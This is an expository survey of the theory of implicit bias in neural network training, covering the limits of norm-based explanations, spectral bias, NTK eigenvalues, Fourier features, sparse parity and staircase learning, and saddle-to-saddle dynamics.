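With W22 = 0.01 and W11 = 101, for example, the singular values are about 101 and 0.0001. As the loss goes to zero, the absolute value of W11 grows without limit, and therefore so does every norm of W. The same holds for quasi-norms, which satisfy a weaker form of the triangle inequality.

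For common random initializations, the starting determinant is positive with probability ½, however small the weights are. The argument assumes that the loss goes to zero. Razin and Cohen prove this only for two factors whose product starts as a small positive multiple of the identity, but in their experiments the loss also went to zero with deeper factorizations and random initializations.

The result doesn't depend on W22 being exactly zero. If W22 = 0.01, the exact solution with W11 = 100 has rank one, while the Frobenius norm is smallest at W11 = 0. A positive determinant rules out every exact solution with W11 below 100. The norm then stays finite but far from its minimum. This rules out norms as a general explanation but leaves rank as a possible one.

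### A single ReLU unit

Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, rule out much more than norms. They ask whether there is any function 𝓡(w) of the weights such that gradient flow always ends at an interpolating solution with the smallest 𝓡. Their model is a single unit, ReLU(w·x), trained on squared error from w = 0.

If the activation function always increases, the answer is yes. Each target then fixes the value of w·x exactly, as in a linear model, and training ends at the interpolating weights nearest the start. With ReLU, a target of zero requires only that w·x be zero or negative. Vardi and Shamir use three examples:

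| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

The first two examples force w1 = 5 and w2 = −1. For any positive γ, the third requires only that w3 be at most 1. The solution with the smallest norm is (5, −1, 0).

Early in training, w2 rises above zero. The unit's output on the third example is then positive, and correcting it pushes w3 below zero. Later, w2 falls far enough for this output to reach zero, so the third example stops contributing to the gradient and w3 stops changing. The final value of w3 is about −0.04 for γ = 1, −0.11 for γ = 2 and −0.21 for γ = 5.

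All three datasets have the same set of interpolating solutions, yet training converges to a different one each time. Any 𝓡 that explains all three outcomes must take its smallest value on this set at all three end points, so it has the same value at each. Vardi and Shamir extend the argument to show that 𝓡 must be constant everywhere except possibly at w = 0, so it can't explain why training converges to one solution rather than another.

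They prove an approximate version. If gradient flow reaches an interpolating solution, that solution's norm is at most twice the smallest possible. In the examples above, it exceeds the minimum by less than 0.1 percent. A factor of two is often enough to prove that a model generalizes, so the failure of an exact description need not matter much in practice.

Adding a trainable output weight v makes the model v·ReLU(w·x). A function of the weights can then capture only a preference for balance between the layers, which follows from the conservation of v² − ‖w‖². This preference does not determine whether the norms are small or the weights are sparse.

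Similar limits hold outside neural networks. Vardi and Shamir report that Suggala and colleagues (2018) and Dauber and colleagues (2020) constructed convex problems in which variants of gradient descent don't reach the nearest solution, or in which no reasonable regularization function explains the result. Dauber and colleagues studied stochastic convex optimization.

These theorems leave two options. One is to restrict the parametrization, as in the diagonal linear network, where mirror flow provably minimizes a known potential that depends on the starting scale. The other is to let 𝓡 depend on the training data. Vardi and Shamir point out that this dependence needs some restriction, because otherwise one could set 𝓡 to 0 at the solution that training finds and to 1 everywhere else.

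### Estimating the penalty from trained networks

Rudoler and colleagues infer a penalty from the loss gradient at the trained weights. They search within a chosen family of penalties, and these penalties may depend on the data. In the earlier ridge example, the loss gradient at the solution (0.83, 1.67) is about (−1.67, −3.33), and the gradient of w1² + w2² is (1.67, 3.33). The two cancel if the penalty's coefficient is 1, the value of λ used in that example.

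But the penalty 1.67·|w1| + 3.33·|w2| has the same gradient at that point, so you can't tell from one trained model which form of penalty is right. Rudoler and colleagues had this problem with a linear regression on ten inputs, stopped early. Theory predicts a quadratic penalty with 55 free coefficients, but one trained model gives only ten equations. They recovered the predicted penalty by combining models trained on ten different datasets. They could also fit a simpler penalty, with ten coefficients, from a single model. This penalty differed from the theoretical one, but training with it to convergence gave exactly the same weights as stopping early.

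Rudoler and colleagues then studied dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training. In theory, dropout in linear models acts as a form of ridge penalty that adapts to the data. They trained networks of several widths and depths on MNIST with dropout and fitted an ordinary ridge penalty to each. The fitted penalty accounted for only a small part of the loss gradient, and networks retrained with it instead of dropout did not match the originals' test performance. A plain ridge penalty therefore does not fully explain dropout in these networks, but a richer family of penalties might still fit.

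## Frequency: slowly varying functions are fitted first

Fourier analysis splits a function into waves, and gradient-based training usually fits the low-frequency waves before the high-frequency ones. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, call this tendency spectral bias, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, call it the frequency principle.

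### Two meanings of frequency

The wave sin(2πkz) has frequency k, meaning that it completes k cycles as z goes from 0 to 1. Essentially any function on that interval is a sum of such waves with suitable amplitudes and shifts. A function has low frequency if it consists mostly of waves with small k, so that its output changes gradually with its input.

In image classifiers, spectral bias concerns what Xu and colleagues call "response frequency", which is how quickly the classifier's output changes as the pixel values change. They distinguish it from image frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next within a picture. Fine stripes, for example, have a high image frequency. A classifier that adds up the brightness of the even-numbered columns and subtracts that of the odd-numbered ones detects only the finest stripes, but its response frequency is low because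 its output is a linear function of the pixels.

### The order of fitting

Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 samples of a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, ..., 50. The network fitted the waves from lowest frequency to highest. It did so even when amplitude increased with frequency, from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, so that the fast waves contributed most of the loss. Xu and colleagues found the same order in a tanh network trained on sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x). Three of them had already reported it on image data in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018), independently of Rahaman and colleagues.

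Rahaman and colleagues also moved the weights of trained networks a fixed distance in random directions and measured how much of each wave remained. High-frequency components were much less robust than low-frequency ones, which suggests that only finely tuned weights can express them. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) attributes the late learning of high frequencies to the small volume of such weight settings. The perturbation experiment doesn't establish this, because it tests only weights near those that training has already reached.

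Computing every wave is infeasible for images, which have hundreds of inputs or more, so both groups used indirect tests. Rahaman and colleagues added waves as noise to the labels of two MNIST classes. Slow waves hurt validation performance, but fast waves barely changed the best validation loss reached during training, because the network learned the digits before it fitted the noise. Xu and colleagues averaged each label with those of nearby images and treated the result as the low-frequency part of the target. Networks, including the large convolutional network VGG16, fitted this part faster than the remainder on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

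### Eigenvalues in the lazy regime

In the lazy regime, the NTK determines the fitting times. Let e be the vector of errors on the training examples and K the matrix of NTK values between pairs of those examples. Under gradient flow on half the sum of squared errors, de/dt = −Ke. The component of e along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ therefore shrinks as exp(−λt), falling to 5 percent of its initial value after a time of about 3/λ.

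If the inputs are evenly spaced on a circle, the kernel of a standard wide network depends only on the angle between two inputs. Each row of K is then a shifted copy of the row above, so its eigenvectors are sines and cosines. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) calculated the eigenvalues for a ReLU network with biases and one hidden layer, the only layer trained. Up to a common factor, the eigenvalue at frequency k is 1/(π²k²) for odd k ≥ 3 and (k² + 1)/(π²(k² − 1)²) for even k ≥ 2.

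| Frequency k | Eigenvalue, up to a common factor | Fitting time relative to k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.226 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.0113 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.00104 | 217 |
| 30 | 0.000113 | 2,004 |

A wave with ten times the frequency takes about 100 times as long to fit, as the rows for 3 and 30 show. The ratio of times between 1 and 10 is larger because the eigenvalue for k = 1 is above the general pattern.

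Basri and colleagues tested this by training networks on one wave at a time. In networks with biases and one, five or ten hidden layers, the time to fit a wave of frequency k grew as k to a power between 1.94 and 2.11. In another run, they trained a network on a sum of waves with frequencies 4 and 14. It fitted the frequency-4 wave after 50 epochs and the whole target after about 22,000. The eigenvalues predict that the two fitting times should differ by a factor of only about 15 for equal relative accuracy, so this run illustrates the predicted order of fitting but doesn't match the predicted rate.

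The gap widens with dimension. For inputs on the unit sphere in p dimensions, Bietti and Mairal (2019) prove in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* that the nonzero eigenvalues of a two-layer ReLU network fall as k^(−p) when k is large. Fitting a function of ten times the frequency therefore takes about 10^p times as long, which is 100 for a circle, 1,000 for an ordinary sphere and 10 billion for p = 10. On the ordinary sphere, Basri and colleagues measured exponents of 2.87 and 3.13 in networks with biases. If only the output layer trains, the eigenvalues fall as k^(−p−2), which makes the factor 100 times larger.

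Lower frequencies aren't always learned first, however. For inputs on the unit circle, a two-layer ReLU network without biases can learn cos(4θ) but not cos(3θ), because it can't represent odd frequencies above 1. Each hidden unit computes ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, where z is linear in the input. The z term has frequency 1, and the |z| term contains only even frequencies because it has the same value at opposite points of the circle.

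The eigenvalues also determine which interpolating function lazy training reaches. Starting from zero output, it reaches the one with the smallest sum of a_k²/λ_k, where a_k is the amplitude of wave k. For example, if there are eight training points, one every 45 degrees, with targets cos(θ), the wave cos(7θ) also fits them exactly. The sum is smallest when waves that agree at the training points have amplitudes proportional to their eigenvalues. With the kernel above, the amplitude of cos(7θ) in the solution is therefore only 0.9 percent of the amplitude of cos(θ).

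Fitting a slowly varying function works well if the true rule is cos(θ). If the rule is cos(7θ), the network fits every training point but is wrong almost everywhere else. Xu and colleagues give a similar explanation for why networks fail on parity, the product of many ±1 inputs. A small sample of this high-frequency function contains misleading low-frequency components, which the network fits.

### Smoothness of the activation function

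A second explanation doesn't require the weights to stay near their starting values. A network combines its activation functions, and smooth functions contain little of the high frequencies. For a hidden unit tanh(wx) with positive w, the amplitude at sin(kx) is proportional to 1/sinh(πk/(2w)). The unit contains about 560 times as much of frequency 1 as of frequency 5 when w = 1, and about 290,000 times as much when w = ½. Changing the unit's output weight therefore affects the slow part of the network's output far more than the fast part.

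Xu and colleagues prove a version of this for tanh networks with one input and one hidden layer. If the input weights are small and the network hasn't yet fitted either of two frequencies, the loss at the lower frequency has the larger gradient for all but an exponentially small fraction of weight settings. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends the argument to deeper networks.

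A ReLU has a kink, so its amplitude at high frequency k falls as a power of k instead of exponentially. For ReLU networks with d inputs, Rahaman and colleagues show that the amplitude falls as k^(−d−1) in almost all directions, but can fall as slowly as k^(−2) at right angles to a crease. They also bound the amplitudes by a quantity that grows with the weights. In their experiments, the layers' spectral norms rose as the network fitted higher frequencies.

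Some iterative methods fit fast waves before slow ones. The Jacobi method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations, tends to do this on Poisson's equation, which relates a function's curvature to a given source. On a grid with 100 intervals, each step multiplies the error at frequency k by cos(kπ/100). This factor is 0.9995 for k = 1 and 0.951 for k = 10, so the error at k = 1 takes about 100 times as many steps to reduce by the same factor. Xu and colleagues combined the two methods, using a network to fit the slow components and then Jacobi steps to fit the fast ones.

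### Uneven and curved data

The circle calculation assumes evenly spread data. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, analyse a circle divided into regions, each with constant data density. They find that the time to fit frequency k near a point is proportional to k² divided by the local density. The network can therefore fit twice the frequency in the same time where the data is four times as dense. In one of their examples, the network needed 40 epochs to fit the slow component in the sparse region, and by then it had fitted most of the fast component in the dense region. If the fast component is noise, no single stopping time suits both regions. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that frequency bias also occurs for more general uneven data.

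The shape of the data also matters, because the relevant frequency is measured in input space. Rahaman and colleagues placed training points on a flower-shaped curve with L petals, whose distance from the centre is 1 + ½·sin(2πLz) as z runs from 0 to 1 along the curve. With L = 20, the target sin(40πz) oscillates 20 times along the curve, but it equals twice the distance from the centre, minus 2, which varies slowly in the plane. On a circle, the network would have to produce all 20 oscillations. In the experiments, networks learned the same mixture of waves, with frequencies from 20 to 200 along the curve, more easily as the number of petals increased.

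### Oscillating units and Fourier features

Oscillating activation functions can remove the bias. A unit that computes sin(wx) contains only the frequency w, however large w is. Suppose a network's hidden units are fixed sines and cosines, with the same number of each at every frequency in some range. If only the output weights are trained, on enough evenly spaced points to tell the waves apart, then the eigenvalues for these waves are all equal and training fits every wave at the same speed.

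Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, train a ReLU network to represent a single image by mapping each pixel's coordinates to its colour. Networks given the raw coordinates v produce blurry images, so they instead use cos(2πBv) and sin(2πBv) as inputs, where B is a matrix of random numbers with standard deviation σ. Raising σ gives the NTK larger eigenvalues at high frequencies, so the network learns fine detail sooner.

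Tancik and colleagues trained on a quarter of each image's pixels and tested on the rest. The table gives the results in decibels, where an increase of 10 means the mean squared error is one tenth as large.

| Input to the network | Natural images | Images of text |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | 19.32 | 18.40 |
| Sines and cosines along each axis | 24.95 | 27.57 |
| Sines and cosines in random directions | 25.57 | 30.47 |

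The gains from raw coordinates to random directions correspond to errors about 4 times smaller on natural images and 16 times smaller on text.

Removing too much of the bias toward low frequencies makes the network generalize worse. In a test with 32 training points on a line, the training loss kept falling as Tancik and colleagues strengthened the high frequencies, but the test loss was lowest at an intermediate setting. With too much high-frequency content, the network oscillates between the training points. The width σ of the distribution of frequencies mattered far more than its shape. Training the frequencies together with the weights didn't help, because they stayed close to their initial values, so practitioners have to choose σ for each kind of signal.

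### Frequency in image classifiers

In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) measured the frequency of the functions that networks learned on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changes to training that improved CIFAR-10 accuracy tended to raise the function's frequency overall, but lowered it near examples of each class. On ImageNet, the learned functions had higher frequencies on classes with more varied images.

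Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They gradually blended one image into another within a single band of image frequencies and measured how much the model's output changed. Their score divides the sensitivity to the low band by the sensitivity to the high band. The score is only a proxy for response frequency, since a classifier can detect fine stripes with a slowly varying function, as in the earlier example.

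To vary the score, Chang and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in the ResNet-50 version of CLIP with smoother functions and fine-tuned the model on CIFAR-10. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary ReLU, and lower values give smoother functions. CIFAR-10.1 is a separate test set with the same classes but slightly different images. The last column gives accuracy under projected gradient descent, an attack that uses the model's gradients to find small pixel changes that cause errors.

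| β | Low-band to high-band sensitivity | CIFAR-10.1 accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.59 | 90.2% | 41.2% |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 90.9% | 40.7% |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 91.4% | 28.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 92.3% | 26.6% |

A stronger preference for low image frequencies was associated with better accuracy on the shifted test set but much lower resistance to the attack. The best setting also depended on the task and architecture. On iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs, the ResNets did best with β = 0.9, while a vision transformer did best when Chang and colleagues slightly weakened its low-frequency preference.

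The loss of robustness may not be due to frequency alone, because smoother activations can also give an attacker more useful gradients. Under Pixle, an attack that rearranges pixels using only the model's output scores, accuracy showed no steady trend across the three architectures.

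## Degree: parities and staircase functions

Functions of bits have a version of Fourier analysis that uses products of bits instead of waves. The number of bits in a product plays a role similar to frequency.

### Functions of bits as sums of products

Code each bit as +1 or −1. Every function of n such bits is a weighted sum of products of inputs, and there is only one way to write it. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is

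maj(x1, x2, x3) = ½·x1 + ½·x2 + ½·x3 − ½·x1·x2·x3.

The function's degree is the largest number of inputs in any one product, which is 3 here. If all combinations of input values are equally likely, different products are uncorrelated, so the weight on a product is the average, over all combinations, of the function times that product.

A sparse parity is the product of k out of n bits, where the learner does not know which k. Its label is uncorrelated with every other product, including products of only some of the right bits. When k = 3, a learner that has found two of the right bits still can't use them to predict the label better than chance, so it can't tell that they are right.

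For n = 50 and k = 3 there are 50·49·48/6 = 19,600 candidate subsets. Twenty random examples are usually enough to identify the right one, because a wrong subset agrees with each example with probability ½, so the chance that any wrong subset fits all 20 is below 2 percent. The hard part is the computation. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds the subset quickly if the labels contain no errors, but gradient descent does not solve the problem this way.

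### The statistical-query bound

In the statistical-query model, a learner chooses bounded functions of input and label and receives their averages, each accurate to within a tolerance τ, rather than seeing individual examples. A gradient is an average of this kind, so gradient descent with approximate gradients fits the model, as *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) explains.

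For any one query, at most 1/τ² candidate parities give an answer more than τ away from the answer for random labels. With τ = 0.1, a query can test at most 100 of the 19,600 candidates, so covering them all takes about 196 queries. With τ = 0.01, two queries might be enough, but estimating an average that precisely takes about 10,000 examples. In general, the number of queries divided by τ² must be at least of order n^k, so a learner of this kind can do little better than try every subset.

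### A long plateau with hidden progress

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues found that ordinary networks come close to this limit. They trained 15 types of network on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 bits out of n = 10, 20 or 30, using fresh random examples at every step. Every type solved every problem in at least a fifth of the runs at its best learning rate. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, though the power increased for larger n. In most cases the error stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

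Several results suggest that such a curve does not come from random search. A random search would sometimes succeed early by luck, but none of a million training runs did. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly on which examples the network saw. Barak and colleagues also found that the largest change in any single weight since the start of training grew steadily while the loss was flat, and that it behaved differently in networks trained on pure noise.

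The progress comes from small differences between gradients. For a ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, with a loss of minus the label y times the unit's output, the gradient for weight i is the average of −y·x_i, counting only inputs whose bits have a positive sum. The product y·x_i contains k − 1 bits if input i is relevant, because x_i cancels out, and k + 1 bits if it is irrelevant. The condition on the sum is essentially a majority vote, and majority has smaller coefficients on larger products. The table gives the gradient sizes for n = 51.

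| Bits in the parity | Gradient for relevant weights | Gradient for irrelevant weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 |
| 6 | 0.00007 | 0.000008 |

For odd k, both gradients are zero in this example, so the unit needs a bias term. With k = 4 and a batch of 100 examples, the random error in each gradient is about 0.07, roughly 60 times the signal. But the signal always acts on the same weights, while the errors change direction from step to step. A batch of order n^k examples makes the signal detectable in one step, so training needs fewer steps but a larger batch.

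The relevant weights then grow faster as they get larger. Barak and colleagues show this in a simplified network that splits the inputs into k groups, each containing one relevant input, computes a weighted sum of each group, and multiplies the sums together. The gradient for each relevant weight is proportional to the product of the other relevant weights. If all the relevant weights equal v, gradient flow gives dv/dt = v^(k−1). For k = 3 and v(0) = 1, the solution is v = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. The irrelevant weights stay at 1 and act as noise. With 1,000 inputs per group, the error is approximately as follows.

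| Time t | Relevant weights | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 49.2% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 32% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.2% |

The weights grow tenfold before the error moves by one percentage point.

Lazy training can't amplify features in this way, because its features are fixed. Barak and colleagues show that a fixed set must contain on the order of n^k features to fit every sparse parity with a reasonable margin. Their networks were far smaller, so the networks must have learned their features.

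### Staircases

The parity x1·x2·x3 and the staircase x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 both have degree 3 and depend on the same three inputs. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, prove that a two-layer network trained by SGD can learn the staircase, but not the parity, from a number of examples proportional to n. Any linear method on fixed features needs on the order of n³ examples to learn either function.

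The first term of the staircase makes the difference because it gives the label y a correlation of 1 with x1, so the weight on x1 grows immediately. The weight on x2 gets no such signal at first, because y·x2 averages to zero. Once a hidden unit responds to x1, its slope also varies with x1, and the gradient for the weight on x2 picks up the average of y·x1·x2, which is 1 in the staircase. When the unit responds to both inputs, the term x1·x2·x3 provides a signal for the weight on x3 in the same way. In the parity, y·x1·x2 equals x3, which averages to zero, so responding to x1 would not provide a signal for the weight on x2.

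Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turn this into a measure called the leap. When the function's products are put in order, each one adds some number of inputs that no earlier product contained. The largest of these numbers depends on the order, and the leap is its smallest possible value. They conjecture that SGD on fresh examples needs about n^(L−1) steps to learn a function of leap L, or about n steps if L is 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each step takes time proportional to n, so total time grows as n^L, or as n² when L is 1.

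| Function | Degree | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 | 3 | 1 | n |
| x1 + x1·x2·x3 | 3 | 2 | n |
| x1·x2·x3 | 3 | 3 | n² |
| x1·x2·x3 + x1·x2·x3·x4·x5·x6 | 6 | 3 | n² |
| x1·x2·x3·x4·x5·x6 | 6 | 6 | n⁵ |

Adding x1·x2·x3 to the six-bit parity lowers the leap-based scaling from n⁵ to n², or from 10 billion to 10,000 when n = 100, so the longer formula is easier to learn. Degree measures difficulty well in the lazy regime, where a function of degree D needs on the order of n^D examples whatever its other terms are, but the leap is a better measure in the rich regime.

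In a test with 100 inputs and 300 hidden units, the target was a sum of four nested products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The network learned the products in that order, with a plateau before each new one.

The conjecture assumes independent inputs, uniform bits or Gaussian numbers, and a number of relevant inputs that stays fixed as n grows. It concerns fully connected networks whose starting weights favour no direction, and excludes a negligible set of functions whose coefficients cancel in special ways. Abbe and colleagues prove the upper bound only for certain functions of Gaussian inputs, with the two layers trained one after the other and the first-layer weights kept within fixed limits. For bits, they prove a matching lower bound for methods that use correlational queries. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) defines a correlational query as a request for only the average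 of the label times some function of the input.

The first plateau also lasts longer when the weights start smaller. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) calculates that when the first r layers start at a small scale ε, the plateau's length grows as ln(1/ε) for r = 2 and as ε^(−(r−2)) for larger r. The length is also inversely proportional to the strength of the correlation between label and inputs. A parity of two or more bits has no such correlation, so the theory doesn't cover it.

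### Reused data, biased inputs and curricula

The leap results assume each example appears once. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) shows that using the same batch just twice removes the leap limit for many functions of Gaussian inputs. After the first step, a unit's output on an example already depends on that example's label, so the second gradient contains powers of the label. Suppose y = z³ − 3z, where z is the input's component in an unknown direction. The average of y·z is zero, but the average of y³·z is 324, so the second step can find the direction. Functions that are symmetric in z, such as fourth-degree polynomials with only even powers, remain hard.

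Powers of the label don't help with parities, because y³ = y when y is +1 or −1. Yet Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, found that small datasets speed up parity learning too. For a parity of 6 out of 20 bits, gradient descent took 1,500 steps on 16,384 examples and more than 2,000 steps on all 1,048,576 possible inputs. Each step on the small dataset also required much less computation, so the total was about 100 times smaller.

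Liu and colleagues argue that the speed-up arises because chance correlations in small samples make the second layer grow sooner, which enlarges the first layer's gradients. In support of this, training on a small dataset with random labels gave a similar speed-up, and adjusting the layers' starting scales or learning rates removed much of the gap.

Uneven inputs can help more directly. If each bit has an average of 0.5 instead of 0, the label x1·x2·x3 has a covariance of about 0.19 with each relevant input and none with the others. In *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) prove that such random biases give most sparse functions a leap of 1, and that a two-layer network can then learn them from about n² examples. The benefit shrinks quickly for weak biases or long products. With an average of 0.1,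 the covariance above falls to 0.01.

A curriculum can exploit this by starting with biased inputs and switching to unbiased ones once the network has found the relevant direction. Cornacchia and colleagues prove that this schedule works for functions that depend on one unknown direction of a Gaussian input.

### Several parity features in one dataset

Real datasets usually offer more than one way to predict the label. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, imitates this with noisy parity features. Each feature has its own block of d bits, and the parity of half of those bits matches the label in a chosen fraction of examples. Paren compares a three-layer network of width 320 with a small three-block transformer.

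With a single noise-free feature and 8,000 training examples, both models reliably learned features of up to 16 bits. These examples cover only about an eighth of the possible 16-bit inputs, so both models learned the parity rather than memorizing the data. With 80,000 examples and the same 10,000 steps, the three-layer network learned a 22-bit feature, but the transformer got worse. The table shows the transformer's accuracy on an 18-bit feature, first with 10,000 steps and then with the number of steps increased in proportion to the data.

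| Training examples | Train / test, 10,000 steps | Train / test, proportional steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% / 54% | 82% / 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% / 76% | 87% / 71% |
| 80,000 | 51% / 50% | 100% / 100% |

With 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer couldn't even fit its training data, so the problem was slow training and not overfitting.

When a dataset had two features, both models learned to use the more predictive one if they had at least 80,000 examples and the transformer trained for proportionally longer. A harder test combined one perfect feature with five weak features, each right 60 percent of the time. A majority vote of the weak features is right about 68 percent of the time. With 8,000 examples, both models fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they generally failed to use the perfect feature once it had 10 or more bits. When the weak features had two bits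 each, the models failed to use the perfect feature only when it had 14 bits. Unlimited fresh data improved the three-layer network's accuracy, but the transformer often did worse.

The last dataset had five features. Longer features were more predictive, and each was needed for some examples that the shorter ones got wrong. No model came close to 100 percent test accuracy. A small transformer did best with 8,000 examples, at about 78 percent, and the three-layer networks did best with more data. Across the experiments, transformers handled noise better and long features worse. The architecture may not be the only reason, since at equal width settings the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, and the two models also used different learning rates and regularization.

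## Simple patterns before complex ones during training

Networks learn the short products in a staircase function before the long ones, and the low-frequency waves in a mixture before the high-frequency ones. Researchers have proposed two versions of a similar order for ordinary data. In the first, the function that the network computes grows more complex during training. In the second, called the distributional simplicity bias, the network relies first on simple statistics of its inputs, such as averages, and only later on statistics that combine many input variables. Either order can affect the final solution, because gradients shrink once simple patterns fit the data, and complex ones may then never develop. Stopping training early also leaves mostly the simple patterns.

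### Linear functions first

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tested the first version on binary classification tasks, such as distinguishing the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. They trained each network using plain SGD with small steps and compared it with a linear classifier.

Their measure uses mutual information. I(F; Y) is how much information the network's predictions F give about the labels Y, and I(F; Y | L) is how much they still give once the linear classifier's predictions L are known. The difference is the part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains.

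When the network first matched the best linear classifier on this CIFAR-10 task, the linear classifier explained 80 percent of its performance. A random classifier equally informative about the labels would have explained 31 percent. The amount explained by the linear classifier then stayed roughly constant while the network improved, so later training added to the linear part without erasing it.

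Several linear classifiers do equally well on this task. Nakkiran and colleagues picked the one that best matched the network, and this choice may have raised the 80 percent figure. They also point out that a network can agree with a linear classifier on most images and still have a complicated decision boundary.

### Simple statistics first

The first-order statistics of a set of images are the average values of the pixels. Second-order statistics are the covariances between pairs of pixels, and higher orders involve products of three or more pixel values. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) made three synthetic copies of CIFAR-10 that preserve progressively more of these statistics. They trained a ResNet18 on each copy and on the real images, starting from the same weights each time, and tested each network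 on real images.

| Training images | Statistics preserved | Steps for which test accuracy matched training on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from one Gaussian distribution per class | means and covariances | about 50 |
| Output of generative adversarial networks | some higher orders too | about 1,000 |
| Output of a diffusion model | higher orders more accurately | about 2,000 |

The Gaussian samples look nothing like photographs, yet for the first 50 steps they were as useful for training as the real images.

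A classifier can come to use more complex statistics of its data without becoming more complex in shape, as Refinetti and colleagues show with a single trainable unit. Its decision boundary is a straight line (or plane) throughout training. But its weights first align with the difference between the class means, then with Fisher's linear discriminant, which also uses covariances, and finally shift in a direction that depends on fourth-order statistics.

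For example, suppose two equally common Gaussian classes have means that differ by (2, 2), and within each class the two inputs are uncorrelated with variances 1 and 9. The difference of means gives weights proportional to (1, 1), which classify 74 percent of examples correctly. Fisher's discriminant divides each weight by its input's variance, giving weights proportional to (1, 1/9), which classify 85 percent correctly. Conversely, two Gaussian classes with different covariances generally need a curved boundary, even though their means and covariances describe them completely.

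Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on synthetic ones. In one test, they edited the images of one class to match the means and covariances of another, changing the pixels as little as possible. A person would still recognize the original image in many of them. But after about 1,000 training steps, one family of networks assigned more than 40 percent of the edited CIFAR-10 images to the class whose statistics had been copied, compared with 10 percent for random guessing.

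Another test used random images that matched only the low-order statistics of each class. Accuracy peaked first on images with the right distribution for each separate pixel, then later and higher on images with the right covariances. Both accuracies then declined, often to below chance on CIFAR-10. The loss on these images falls and then rises because the network comes to depend on patterns they lack. On MNIST the decline was small, probably because means and covariances are enough to produce recognizable digits. Network size had little effect on these curves.

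### From saddle to saddle

Some training curves alternate between long plateaus and sudden drops. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain this pattern by showing how a large network can behave like a smaller one:

1. A wide network can reproduce a narrow one exactly, for instance by setting the weights of the extra units to zero. If the narrow network has reached a point where its gradient is zero, the wide network's gradient is zero there too. For the wide network, this point is usually a saddle, because the extra units could lower the loss if they had suitable weights.
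2. Gradient flow preserves this narrowness. Two units with equal weights receive equal gradients and stay equal, and a ReLU unit with zero weights stays at zero.
3. In practice the extra weights are small but not exactly zero, and near the saddle they grow at different speeds. By the time one unit or component is large, the others are still negligible. The network then behaves like one with a single extra unit and approaches that network's solution, which is the next saddle.

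A function is simple for an architecture if the architecture can express it with few units. As training proceeds, linear networks learn functions of increasing rank, ReLU networks learn functions with more kinks, and convolutional networks use more kernels (the small filters they slide across an image). Attention models use more heads, the units that select which parts of the input to combine.

In linear networks, the growth speeds depend on the data, with stronger singular components growing faster, as in matrix factorization. In linear attention, a simplified attention model, they differ because of the initial weights. Each head multiplies two of its own sets of weights together, so its growth resembles dv/dt = v², and a small initial difference between heads becomes large. If two heads start at 0.001 and 0.0009, the first reaches 1 at t = 999, when the second is only about 0.009.

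Zhang and colleagues used simulations to confirm predictions based on this difference. Making all singular values equal removed every plateau except the first in linear networks, but linear attention still learned in stages. Adding heads shortened the plateaus in linear attention, because the largest starting weights then lie closer together, while adding hidden units to a linear network had little effect.

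The results about saddles and preserved narrowness cover deep networks, but the analysis of growth covers only certain two-layer networks. Some networks also don't learn in stages. Those with large random starting weights start too far from any narrow solution. Networks of tanh units begin with rank-one weights, but their nonlinearity prevents such weights from continuing to act like a single unit.

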